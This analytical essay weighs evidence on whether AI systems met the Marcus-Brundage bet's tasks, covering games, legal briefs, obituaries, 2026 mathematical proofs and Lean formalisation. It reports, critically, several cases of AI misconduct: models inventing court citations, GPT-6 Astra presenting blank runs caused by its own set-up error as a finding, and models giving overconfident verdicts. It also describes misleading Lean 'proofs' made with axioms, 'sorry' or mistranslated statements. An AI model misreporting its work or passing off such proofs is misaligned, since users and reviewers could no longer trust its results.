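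Speed still matters for some games. ARC-AGI-3, Pokémon and *Slay the Spire* mostly wait for the player to decide, but a player who thinks for 46 seconds before acting is too slow for a racing game. AI can probably already learn the basics of most new turn-based games. But "almost any new video game" also covers shooters, racing games and platform games, and Brundage would need evidence that AI can learn those too.

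### Invented cases in court filings

The bet's legal task is to write cogent, persuasive briefs without inventing any cases. A brief is a written argument to a court, and in the United States it relies heavily on earlier decisions. Language models are good at producing citations that look right, so some lawyers and people representing themselves have filed briefs citing decisions that no court made.

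The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known record of these incidents. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) that his database had an estimated 712 court decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reported that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. In a typical entry, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 in May 2026 over one fabricated case.

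These numbers show that people are misusing AI, and that the problem is growing. They can't show how often AI invents cases. For that, one would need

error rate = AI-assisted filings with invented cases ÷ all AI-assisted filings

and nobody knows the bottom number. If Americans had made 100,000 filings with AI's help, 1,492 bad ones would be about 1.5%. If they had made 10 million, it would be 0.015%. The top number is incomplete too. Charlotin's own description, which beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes, explains that the database covers court decisions about invented material, not every fake citation. A fake that no judge noticed isn't in it. The count could therefore rise because more people use AI, because judges have become more suspicious, or because models have got worse.

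In each incident, a person also failed to check the citations. The bet is about the best system available at a modest price, and such a system could look up every case before delivering the brief.

### Tests of legal drafting

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) is a controlled test of how often AI models invent legal citations. It gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. A citation counted as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

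If briefs have 20 citations each, and every citation has the same independent chance of being invented, 78% of briefs would have no invented citations at GPT-4o's rate, but only 26% would at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which creates more chances for error, and they cite more obscure cases, which are harder to check.

Models do worst when they have to recall cases from memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to identify the right legal authority without looking it up, and 20 of them gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Search reduces errors but has not eliminated them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which commercial research tools with search gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models.

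A second pass can catch many of the remaining mistakes. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents with access to a legal database to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors and reliably spotted cases that didn't exist. Its overall F1 of 55% implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That would frustrate a busy judge, but a system checking its own draft can replace any citation it isn't sure about. If GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations and a checker removed 95% of the inventions, about 94% of 20-citation briefs would contain no invented citations.

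Recent systems do much better. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* describes a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for weighing authorities. On 120 legal assignments run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, this version averaged 0.03 serious unsupported claims per assignment, or about four in total. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.59. OpenAI is advertising a product, though outside companies did the scoring. Many of the assignments aren't briefs, and the test counts claims that the supplied documents don't support, which is not quite the same as counting invented cases.

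The same test suggests that getting everything right is now harder than avoiding fabrications. Astra for Law met every requirement on only 20.8% of the assignments. On another benchmark, with questions written by practising lawyers, it earned 90.9% of the points but gave fully correct answers to 53.8% of the questions. These pass marks are probably stricter than the bet's, because a brief can be persuasive without being complete, although omitting an exception or relying on an overruled decision can lose a case.

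A citation to a real case can also be useless. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether a source supports the claim, given the court, the date and the source's authority. A dissenting opinion, for example, is a real source but not the law. The bet's ban on "hallucinating any cases" would not cover this kind of mistake, so the judges would have to penalise it under "cogent".

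There is less evidence on persuasiveness. *BriefMe* (2025) tested models on parts of brief writing, such as summarising arguments, completing them and finding supporting cases, and concluded that they were not yet reliable at the more complex tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had models draft a judgment for a Polish legal exam. The examiners praised the style but gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to have a panel grade briefs on the quality of their prose.

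The bet's judges could give the same case files to an AI system and to experienced lawyers, then ask retired judges to rank the briefs without knowing who wrote them. With search and a thorough check of citations, AI can probably already meet the bet's condition against inventing cases. I expect its writing to be competitive by the end of 2027, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

### Obituaries

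The bet requires an AI to write biographies and obituaries that match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, without obviously inventing facts. Accuracy is easier to check than quality because, as with a film summary, a tester can look for support for each claim, such as a birthplace, a job or a marriage.

Suppose an obituary of about 1,000 words makes 60 such claims, and the system gets each one right independently with the same probability:

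| Accuracy per claim | Chance of an obituary with no errors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

The word "obvious" makes the task easier. Few readers would notice if an obituary gave a graduation year as 1961 instead of 1962, but they would notice an invented Nobel Prize. A system that gets 99% of facts right would make a mistake in almost half of its obituaries, but most of those mistakes might be too minor to count as obvious.

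The legal results are a rough guide to what search and checking could achieve in biography, because writing someone's life story from a folder of reliable sources is similar to writing a legal memo from a folder of documents. The best systems now make very few serious unsupported claims in such memos. Biography has its own problems, such as two people with the same name, or a flattering story that dozens of websites have copied from one another. A system that counts websites instead of tracing the story to its origin would mistake the repetition for confirmation.

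The result could depend on whose obituary the system has to write. A famous person already has an encyclopedia entry, and after their death newspapers publish obituaries that the system could imitate, so a fair test would use someone who has just died and keep those obituaries from the system. A retired engineer known mainly to her colleagues would be a much harder subject. A newspaper reporter would phone her family, and the bet does not specify whether an AI system must do the same or can work from interview notes.

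The writing also has to be engaging, and newer models are not always better at that. Staff at the media company Every, quoted by thezvi, found GPT-6.2 Astra "a real step back for writing". But an obituary is easier to make engaging than a novel because it is short, has a familiar structure and takes its plot from the person's life. A system that searches carefully and checks each claim can probably meet the bet's standard now for people with well-documented lives. Whether it could do so for people who left little in print would depend on how much of the reporting the judges expect AI to do.

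## Can AI make major discoveries and turn written proofs into checked ones?

The last two tasks in the Marcus-Brundage bet are to make major scientific discoveries and to translate written proofs into a form that a proof checker can verify. In 2026, AI proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, which is evidence about both tasks.

### What counts as a discovery

The bet requires AI to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. The historian Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the methods, questions and model solutions that a field shares, and thought that most scientists spend their careers solving puzzles within one. A paradigm shift replaces that shared framework. Three physicists won a Nobel Prize in 2017 for detecting gravitational waves, which confirmed a theory that Einstein had published a century earlier. A discovery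 can therefore be Nobel-caliber without shifting a paradigm, and a strict judge of the bet could reject it.

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano set a similar target with a much later date. In 2016 he proposed building an AI scientist by 2050 that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, a goal he later named the Nobel Turing Challenge. The system has to work largely on its own, and its research should be indistinguishable from that of the best human scientists. The judges of the Marcus-Brundage bet will have months to decide, while Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery holds up and what other scientists think of it.

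### Famous problems solved in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly the same distance apart? The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than most mathematicians had thought possible. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that the model solved the problem autonomously during OpenAI's usual evaluations.

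OpenAI later announced that its Astra model had solved ten more open problems. The solutions came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Yu Bai, an OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, had also been giving the model open questions of his own.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Its model proved in 88 hours that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Clay institute's problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. If most of that money went on this proof,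 the proof cost more than the $1 million of computing that the bet suggests. An academic working on a rival proof suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI's next results took far less computing power per solution. The company gave its agents about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it released 722 papers with solutions to at least 372 of the problems, or about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution used as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with one of OpenAI's public models.

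People seem to have done very little of the mathematics. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi notes one exception, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that took more than one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that others should be able to use the model and repeat the results before anyone accepts OpenAI's claim.

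In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much less data a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one. For yes-or-no questions about random data, the theorem rules out an exponential reduction on most inputs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. People chose the problem and built the system. Other experts then worked through the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that month that they understood it.

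### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing, so mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on what would follow if Riemann was right.

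*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that someone at Anthropic told Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. Claude failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are where Riemann expected, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. On 20 November he released a complete proof in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and did more of the work as the project went on. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of the proof.

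His six weeks are within the bet's suggested limit of ten person-weeks per task. But he is an expert and spent those weeks guiding the mathematics, which is hard to describe as little or no human involvement. The October results meet that condition better, though most of them are less important.

### djbinder's count

Companies tend to announce their best results, so a list of famous proofs may exaggerate how much AI has achieved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoided this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then counting how many had been resolved. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they never resolved more than four in a year.

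The ranking measures fame rather than depth, but it prevents cherry-picking of problems that AI has solved. djbinder also checked whether AI was mainly finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A different ranking gives a similar impression. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and pick the more important one. According to thezvi, the October release included 90 of the 500.

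In all the main cases, a person posed the question. Even the Riemann proof does not fulfill Simon and Newell's theorem prediction on the stricter reading, which requires the computer to think of the theorem too.

### Is a famous proof a paradigm shift?

The best of these results are clearly at the level of a Nobel Prize, although mathematics doesn't have one. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that anyone who had proved even October's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis would instantly have won a Fields Medal, the field's most famous award. It is much less clear whether any of the results is paradigm-shifting.

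The case that AI can make major discoveries begins with why mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026, Terence Tao of UCLA said a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. After a first look at the proof, Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's partial result. Within a week of the Erdős result, people had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

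The case against it is that a proof can settle a question without changing how anyone thinks. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so its truth was no surprise. Keating found that OpenAI's partial result combined many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together. James Maynard, also at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that it was too early to say how much of the full proof was new theory and how much existing technique.

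Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, adds that important advances often depend on asking the right question. Its example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build a picture from far fewer scans. Someone had to suspect this was possible before anyone could try to prove it. The author thinks AI could have sped up the work but probably couldn't have started it.

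By Kuhn's definition, most of the 2026 proofs look like extraordinarily difficult puzzle-solving. The Erdős result is the strongest candidate for something more, because other people have already used its method, but one adapted technique is not a new framework. AI has changed mathematics as a profession through the number of problems it can solve, rather than through what any one solution revealed. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said the October release had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

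The Riemann proof could still contain a paradigm shift. Alpöge said his code was full of garbage, and others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Researchers have started a project on Tao's blog to turn the code into readable text, as Леви reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*. They have more than a year before the bet's deadline to find out what ideas the proof contains.

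### Sciences that need experiments

An AI system can find and check a mathematical proof using only a computer, while research in chemistry, biology and most of physics eventually requires experiments.

In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. AlphaFold is a Nobel-level achievement in building AI, but it does not show that an AI system can make such a discovery with little human help. People chose the problem, designed the system and trained it on structures that other scientists had spent decades measuring.

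Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, did more of a scientist's job. In 2025 FutureHouse asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping certain eye cells clear away debris, and suggested drugs to test. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed further experiments. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. This is a useful lead but far from Nobel level, since drugs that work on cells in a dish often fail in patients.

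Judges would also have to decide which people in the laboratory count as human help. Since the bet excludes physical tasks, it would be consistent to ignore technicians who only follow the system's instructions and to count anyone who chooses the hypothesis or decides which results matter.

AI has had mixed results in physics. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher tried and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity using 400 million tokens. Even a consistent theory would have needed experiments to show that it describes the real world. AI could propose Nobel-level ideas in 2027 that nobody confirms until after the bet ends.

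Judges could reasonably decide that AI has already passed this task if they count mathematics as a science and take "paradigm-shifting" to mean extremely important. If they take it to mean introducing a new framework, AI has not yet clearly done so.

### A proof in three lines

The bet's other mathematical task starts from a proof that somebody has already written. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

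```lean
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers and assumes that *m* is twice *a* and *n* is twice *b*. The second line states the conclusion, that *m* + *n* is twice a whole number. The third line, the proof, replaces *m* and *n* with 2*a* and 2*b*, then expands the right-hand side using `Nat.mul_add`, a known fact about multiplication. Both sides are now the same, so Lean accepts the proof. If the conclusion had been that *m* + *n* equals 2 × *a*, this proof would have failed.

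A person would normally write "clearly, the sum of two even numbers is even" without proving it. Research papers contain many steps like this, and most of the missing arguments are much longer than one line.

### Autoformalisation step by step

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of a proof from ordinary prose into a form that a proof checker can verify. Suppose a paper defines a network as "robust" if it stays connected after losing any one link, and claims that every robust network with *n* points has at least *n* links. Its proof is one sentence: every point clearly has at least two links, so the network has at least *n*.

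The system first has to state the definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already defines networks and connectedness. The paper's term "robust" is new, so the system has to define it using those definitions.

Next the system translates the theorem and finds a mistake in it. A network with a single point and no links is connected and has no link to lose, so it counts as robust, but according to the theorem it should have at least one link. The author obviously meant networks with two or more points. A human reader would hardly notice the omission, but the theorem can't be proved in Lean until the system adds that condition.

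Then it fills the gaps in the argument. Every point in a robust network needs at least two links, because losing the only link to a point would cut it off. Adding up the links at all *n* points therefore gives at least 2*n*. This total counts each link twice, once at each end, so there are at least *n* links.

Finally, the system runs Lean, reads the error messages, repairs the faulty lines and tries again. AI agents do well at this kind of easily checked work in programming. For a long paper, a system may have to repeat all these steps for hundreds of intermediate results, including some that the author cites from other work.

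### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean cannot detect a mistranslation. Suppose the system mistakenly defines a robust network as one that stays connected after the loss of any number of links. No network with two or more points meets this definition, because it would have to stay connected after losing all its links. Every claim about robust networks with two or more points is then true because there are no counterexamples, so Lean would accept a proof that they all have a million links.

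In November 2026 a French engineering student launched Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems. Within days it listed 2,616 as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that the site's own records include valid proofs of mistranslated questions.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two other ways to get a misleading result. An author can add an axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it, or leave in the command `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a step without a proof. Both are easy to detect by listing everything a theorem depends on. A bad translation is harder to catch, since somebody has to read it and understand the mathematics.

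The Riemann proof had an unusual advantage because a formal statement of the hypothesis had been written for Mathlib before there was a proof to check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared it with the statement Alpöge had proved and found them identical. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several separate proof checkers accepted it. Sutherland confirmed that the code's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

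An ordinary research paper comes with no trusted formal statement, so the bet's judges would need experts to read each paper's main theorem and every new definition that theorem uses.

### The largest formalisations

In September 2025, the startup Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. Human volunteers had worked on that formalisation for about 18 months. Ten months after the announcement, somebody submitted a formalisation of the Erdős counterexample to a public benchmark run by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. It was much longer than Gauss's formalisation.

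| Result | Date | Lines of Lean | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | About 25,000 | Three weeks | Supplied an outline and expert guidance |
| Erdős counterexample | July 2026 | 1.2 million | – | Worked alongside the AI |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 17 million, later cut to 76,000 | About six weeks, including finding the proof | One mathematician steered the search |

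The line counts say little about difficulty, since others removed more than 99% of the Riemann code without losing the proof.

The Riemann result is also not a translation in the bet's sense, because there was no published proof to translate. A system that writes its own proof can choose a route that suits Lean, while a translator has to work with the paper's argument. But Claude's job was harder in one respect, because the Riemann library depends directly only on Mathlib and its code had to supply everything else the proof needed. The bet's amendment mostly spares a translator that work.

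### Twenty papers chosen by somebody else

The bet's amended test, which requires AI to succeed on 20 papers out of 20, has rules similar to those of the benchmark that received the Erdős proof. That benchmark, Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, accepts hard problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, perhaps with about a page of extra setup. It prefers problems that already have a published solution in ordinary prose. But reviewers approve each problem in advance, so a system receives a vetted formal statement and has to supply only the proof. The bet's judges would also test the translation of the statement.

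OpenAI's October release covered a much wider range of mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%) came with Lean code, while Daily Maverick reports that about 300 results (81%) were formally verified. At a success rate of 81% per paper, a system would pass the bet's test only about once in 70 attempts. But neither percentage is a real success rate, because OpenAI did not say how many of the other results it had tried to formalise. Some of the papers may also rely on far more unformalised mathematics than the amendment allows.

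The papers themselves could be wrong. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, then retracted it after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson explains in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. No translator could have turned that paper into a valid Lean proof. If 2% of published proofs have irreparable errors, a random set of 20 has a one-in-three chance of including at least one such proof. The judges should replace such a paper or give the system credit for finding the error.

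AI can probably pass this test by the end of 2027, and may be able to now, if the judges allow retries. The greatest risk to Brundage is a mistranslated definition in one of the 20 papers, because Lean would not detect it and the bet allows no failures.

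## Why do informed people disagree about which targets have been met?

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved, out of the ten, "still looks to be approximately zero". He pointed out that machines still make things up, which smart people can usually avoid doing, and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels.

Some of the best evidence for AI arrived after that. OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in October. Late that month, Epoch AI reported that the best models were winning over 90% of runs of *Slay the Spire* at the standard difficulty, though they had struggled to beat the game six months earlier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 followed in November. Marcus might give a slightly higher number today.

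Brundage does not seem to have published his own count. A generous reader could count seven tasks as met: novels, obituaries, games, briefs, code, discoveries and proofs. That reader would have to accept ordinary human reliability on novels, obituaries of well-documented people only, turn-based games as a fair sample of all games, briefs that nobody has compared with a good lawyer's, and professional-quality code in place of bug-free code. The reader would also have to count mathematics as a science and allow retries on the proofs. Each of these choices is defensible, but even if the judges made all of them, Brundage would be one task short of the eight he needs.

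### Doing it once and doing it every time

Marcus's complaint that machines make things up is about reliability. He argues that nobody can count on a model to write a legal brief without inventing a case, though he doesn't deny that a model can do it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. Its 544 prompts are ones that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. To score well on consistency, a model has to answer correctly across the variants and over repeated runs.

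The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When they had to be consistent, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

If its mistakes are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets five answers in a row right about 86% of the time. So an optimist who quotes 97% and a sceptic who quotes 86% can be describing the same model. The sceptic's number matters more for long jobs, where one bad step can spoil the result, and for anyone who has to rely on an answer without checking it. On questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts only 62.5% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

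The main weakness of Humanity's First Exam as evidence against AI is that Kelly and colleagues designed it to expose models' failures. They built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. Reviewers then kept only questions where a failure would look absurd. Models therefore fail these questions more often than they would ordinary easy ones. Kelly and colleagues also tested models without tools, whereas the bet's judges will assess whole systems, which can check their own answers.

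Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. This is evidence against success at the film task and fast video games, but it has almost no bearing on briefs or proofs.

The bet settles this dispute only for the tasks whose wording demands reliable performance.

### Good scores and unacceptable work

A system can also do well on tests but produce work that no employer would accept. Epoch AI looked for this gap by giving models tasks its own staff do and grading the results by the standards it applies to people.

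In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric points. They count this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

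One mistake shows what the missing 35% can involve. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, and could have found the error only by inspecting the set-up.

Epoch AI tried again in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

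OpenAI has found something similar among its researchers. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That average combines very different results, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

The trend favours the optimists. OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March. In February, Marcus cited a finding that AI could do only 2.5% of online work. That figure is from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, more than six times as high. The model still failed on about 84% of the projects, but many of those involved architecture,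 animation or audio, which the bet leaves out.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is sensible for a test of what AI still can't do. But if researchers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will keep failing the trial even as Epoch AI's staff hand over more of their work to it.

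People who are more impressed with AI tend to set targets that don't require it to do a whole job. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this excludes most actual jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition, or "Jagged AGI", because its abilities are still uneven.

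Mollick's evidence comes from a series of ambitious requests. From one prompt, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. When Mollick asked for a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about public building projects. It read the agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. These results show that the model can do much more than answer exam questions. But Mollick set the tasks and judged the results himself, and a plausible business plan doesn't show that the business would be profitable.

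Neither Mollick's requests nor Epoch AI's trial directly tests any of the ten tasks. Epoch AI's results are more relevant to briefs, obituaries and code, which a client or editor has to accept, than to games and machine-checked proofs, where success does not depend on anyone's professional standards.

### Right answers and understanding

Even consistent, professional results would not satisfy some sceptics. In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already achieved general intelligence. The journal also printed a short reply by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro, and Marcus. The three later published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

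By their account, Chen and colleagues rely heavily on benchmark results and treat success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI. There is a good argument for judging by performance, since people cannot directly observe one another's understanding either. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has understood *Othello* asks questions about it. If a system could answer every question a good reader could, including unfamiliar ones, it would be hard to say what it lacked.

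Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that a benchmark score may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. The chatbot Eugene Goostman's success in a Turing test, for example, showed mainly that it could dodge questions.

They also cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes in the data. If a model can correctly answer what is wrong with a patient without seeing the scan, its score on such questions can't measure how well it reads scans. Bamman and colleagues had to discard some of their film questions for the same reason.

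In an experiment on news sources, models often agreed with people on how reliable a source was. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while models tended to give a confident verdict. A test that compared only the final ratings would have missed this difference.

The argument so far supports better tests. Researchers could, for example, include news sources that nobody can fairly rate and give credit for admitting that they can't be rated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that human-like behaviour gives no insight into whether the processes behind it support judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation.

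Their analogy is with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new photographs. Few would conclude that a pigeon has a human grasp of what a person is, but the reason for doubt is that pigeons fail at nearly everything else such a grasp would allow. That doubt is based on further behaviour, as is the evidence that models are overconfident about news. If a system coped well with thousands of unfamiliar and uncertain situations, that would surely be some evidence that its internal processes supported good judgement.

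Their more modest claim, that a high score does not establish general intelligence, is much easier to accept, and test designers sometimes make it too. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), which introduces 2,700 very hard academic questions, warns that high accuracy on them would not by itself suggest AGI. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites earlier warnings that people use benchmark scores to support claims the tasks do not justify.

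Construct validity is also a problem when people draw conclusions from a model's failures. A model that misreads a neon sign has trouble seeing coloured letters, but that is poor evidence about whether it can follow a novel. A model that draws a cluttered chart for Epoch AI may have bad taste in charts and still be good at legal argument. Sceptics who cite absurd mistakes often generalise from a narrow task to a broad ability, as optimists do when they cite high scores.

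The judges of the bet can avoid most of this dispute, because the tasks describe things an AI system must do. They could mark all ten as completed without deciding whether the system understands anything.

Marcus may find the dispute harder to avoid, because he agreed in 2024 that eight successes on the list of ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The *Nature* reply contrasts general intelligence with success on "fixed or curated task batteries", and the list is itself a curated battery. He can reconcile the two positions, since strong evidence isn't proof and the bet's tasks involve new films, new novels and almost any new game. But if a language model does eight of the tasks, he will have to decide whether statistical approximation can amount to general intelligence after all.

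### Tasks that nobody has tried

In September, Marcus counted the tasks that AI had solved. Under his terms with Brundage, the judges will instead ask which tasks are feasible at modest cost. AI could therefore be capable of several of the ten tasks without having solved any of them in public.

AI systems could plausibly do the cheaper tasks already, without anyone having tested them. Companies have little reason to run a blind comparison of AI obituaries with those in the *New York Times*, or to spend $1 million to get a model to follow one new film. Early tests can also badly underestimate a system, as happened when GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold.

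But people can easily be confident about a test that nobody has run. In Epoch AI's trial, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style and still crammed too much information into its graphic, while Epoch AI's own designer produced a clean, simple chart. Many people would have guessed beforehand that a leading model could copy the style from those examples. Alexander was similarly sure in 2022 that Imagen had passed his image test, until Surge AI's evaluators looked at the pictures.

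A task should get more benefit of the doubt when the existing evidence comes from similar work and a direct test would be hard to run. Success at legal memos is fairly good evidence that an AI can write good obituaries, but a good page of fiction is weak evidence that it can write a good book. A trial of 20 obituaries or 20 briefs would be easy to run, so the lack of one will be harder to excuse as the deadline approaches. If nobody has run these trials by the end of 2027, the judges could do so.

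### Have the goalposts moved?

Optimists often accuse critics of demanding something harder whenever AI meets a target, while critics accuse optimists of loosening a target's definition until current systems fit it. The record since 2022 supports both accusations to some extent.

| Date | Whose standard | What would indicate general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Marcus, in his offer to Musk | Any three of five tasks, including cooking |
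| June 2024 | Marcus, clarifying the offer | Three of the five, all by a single system |
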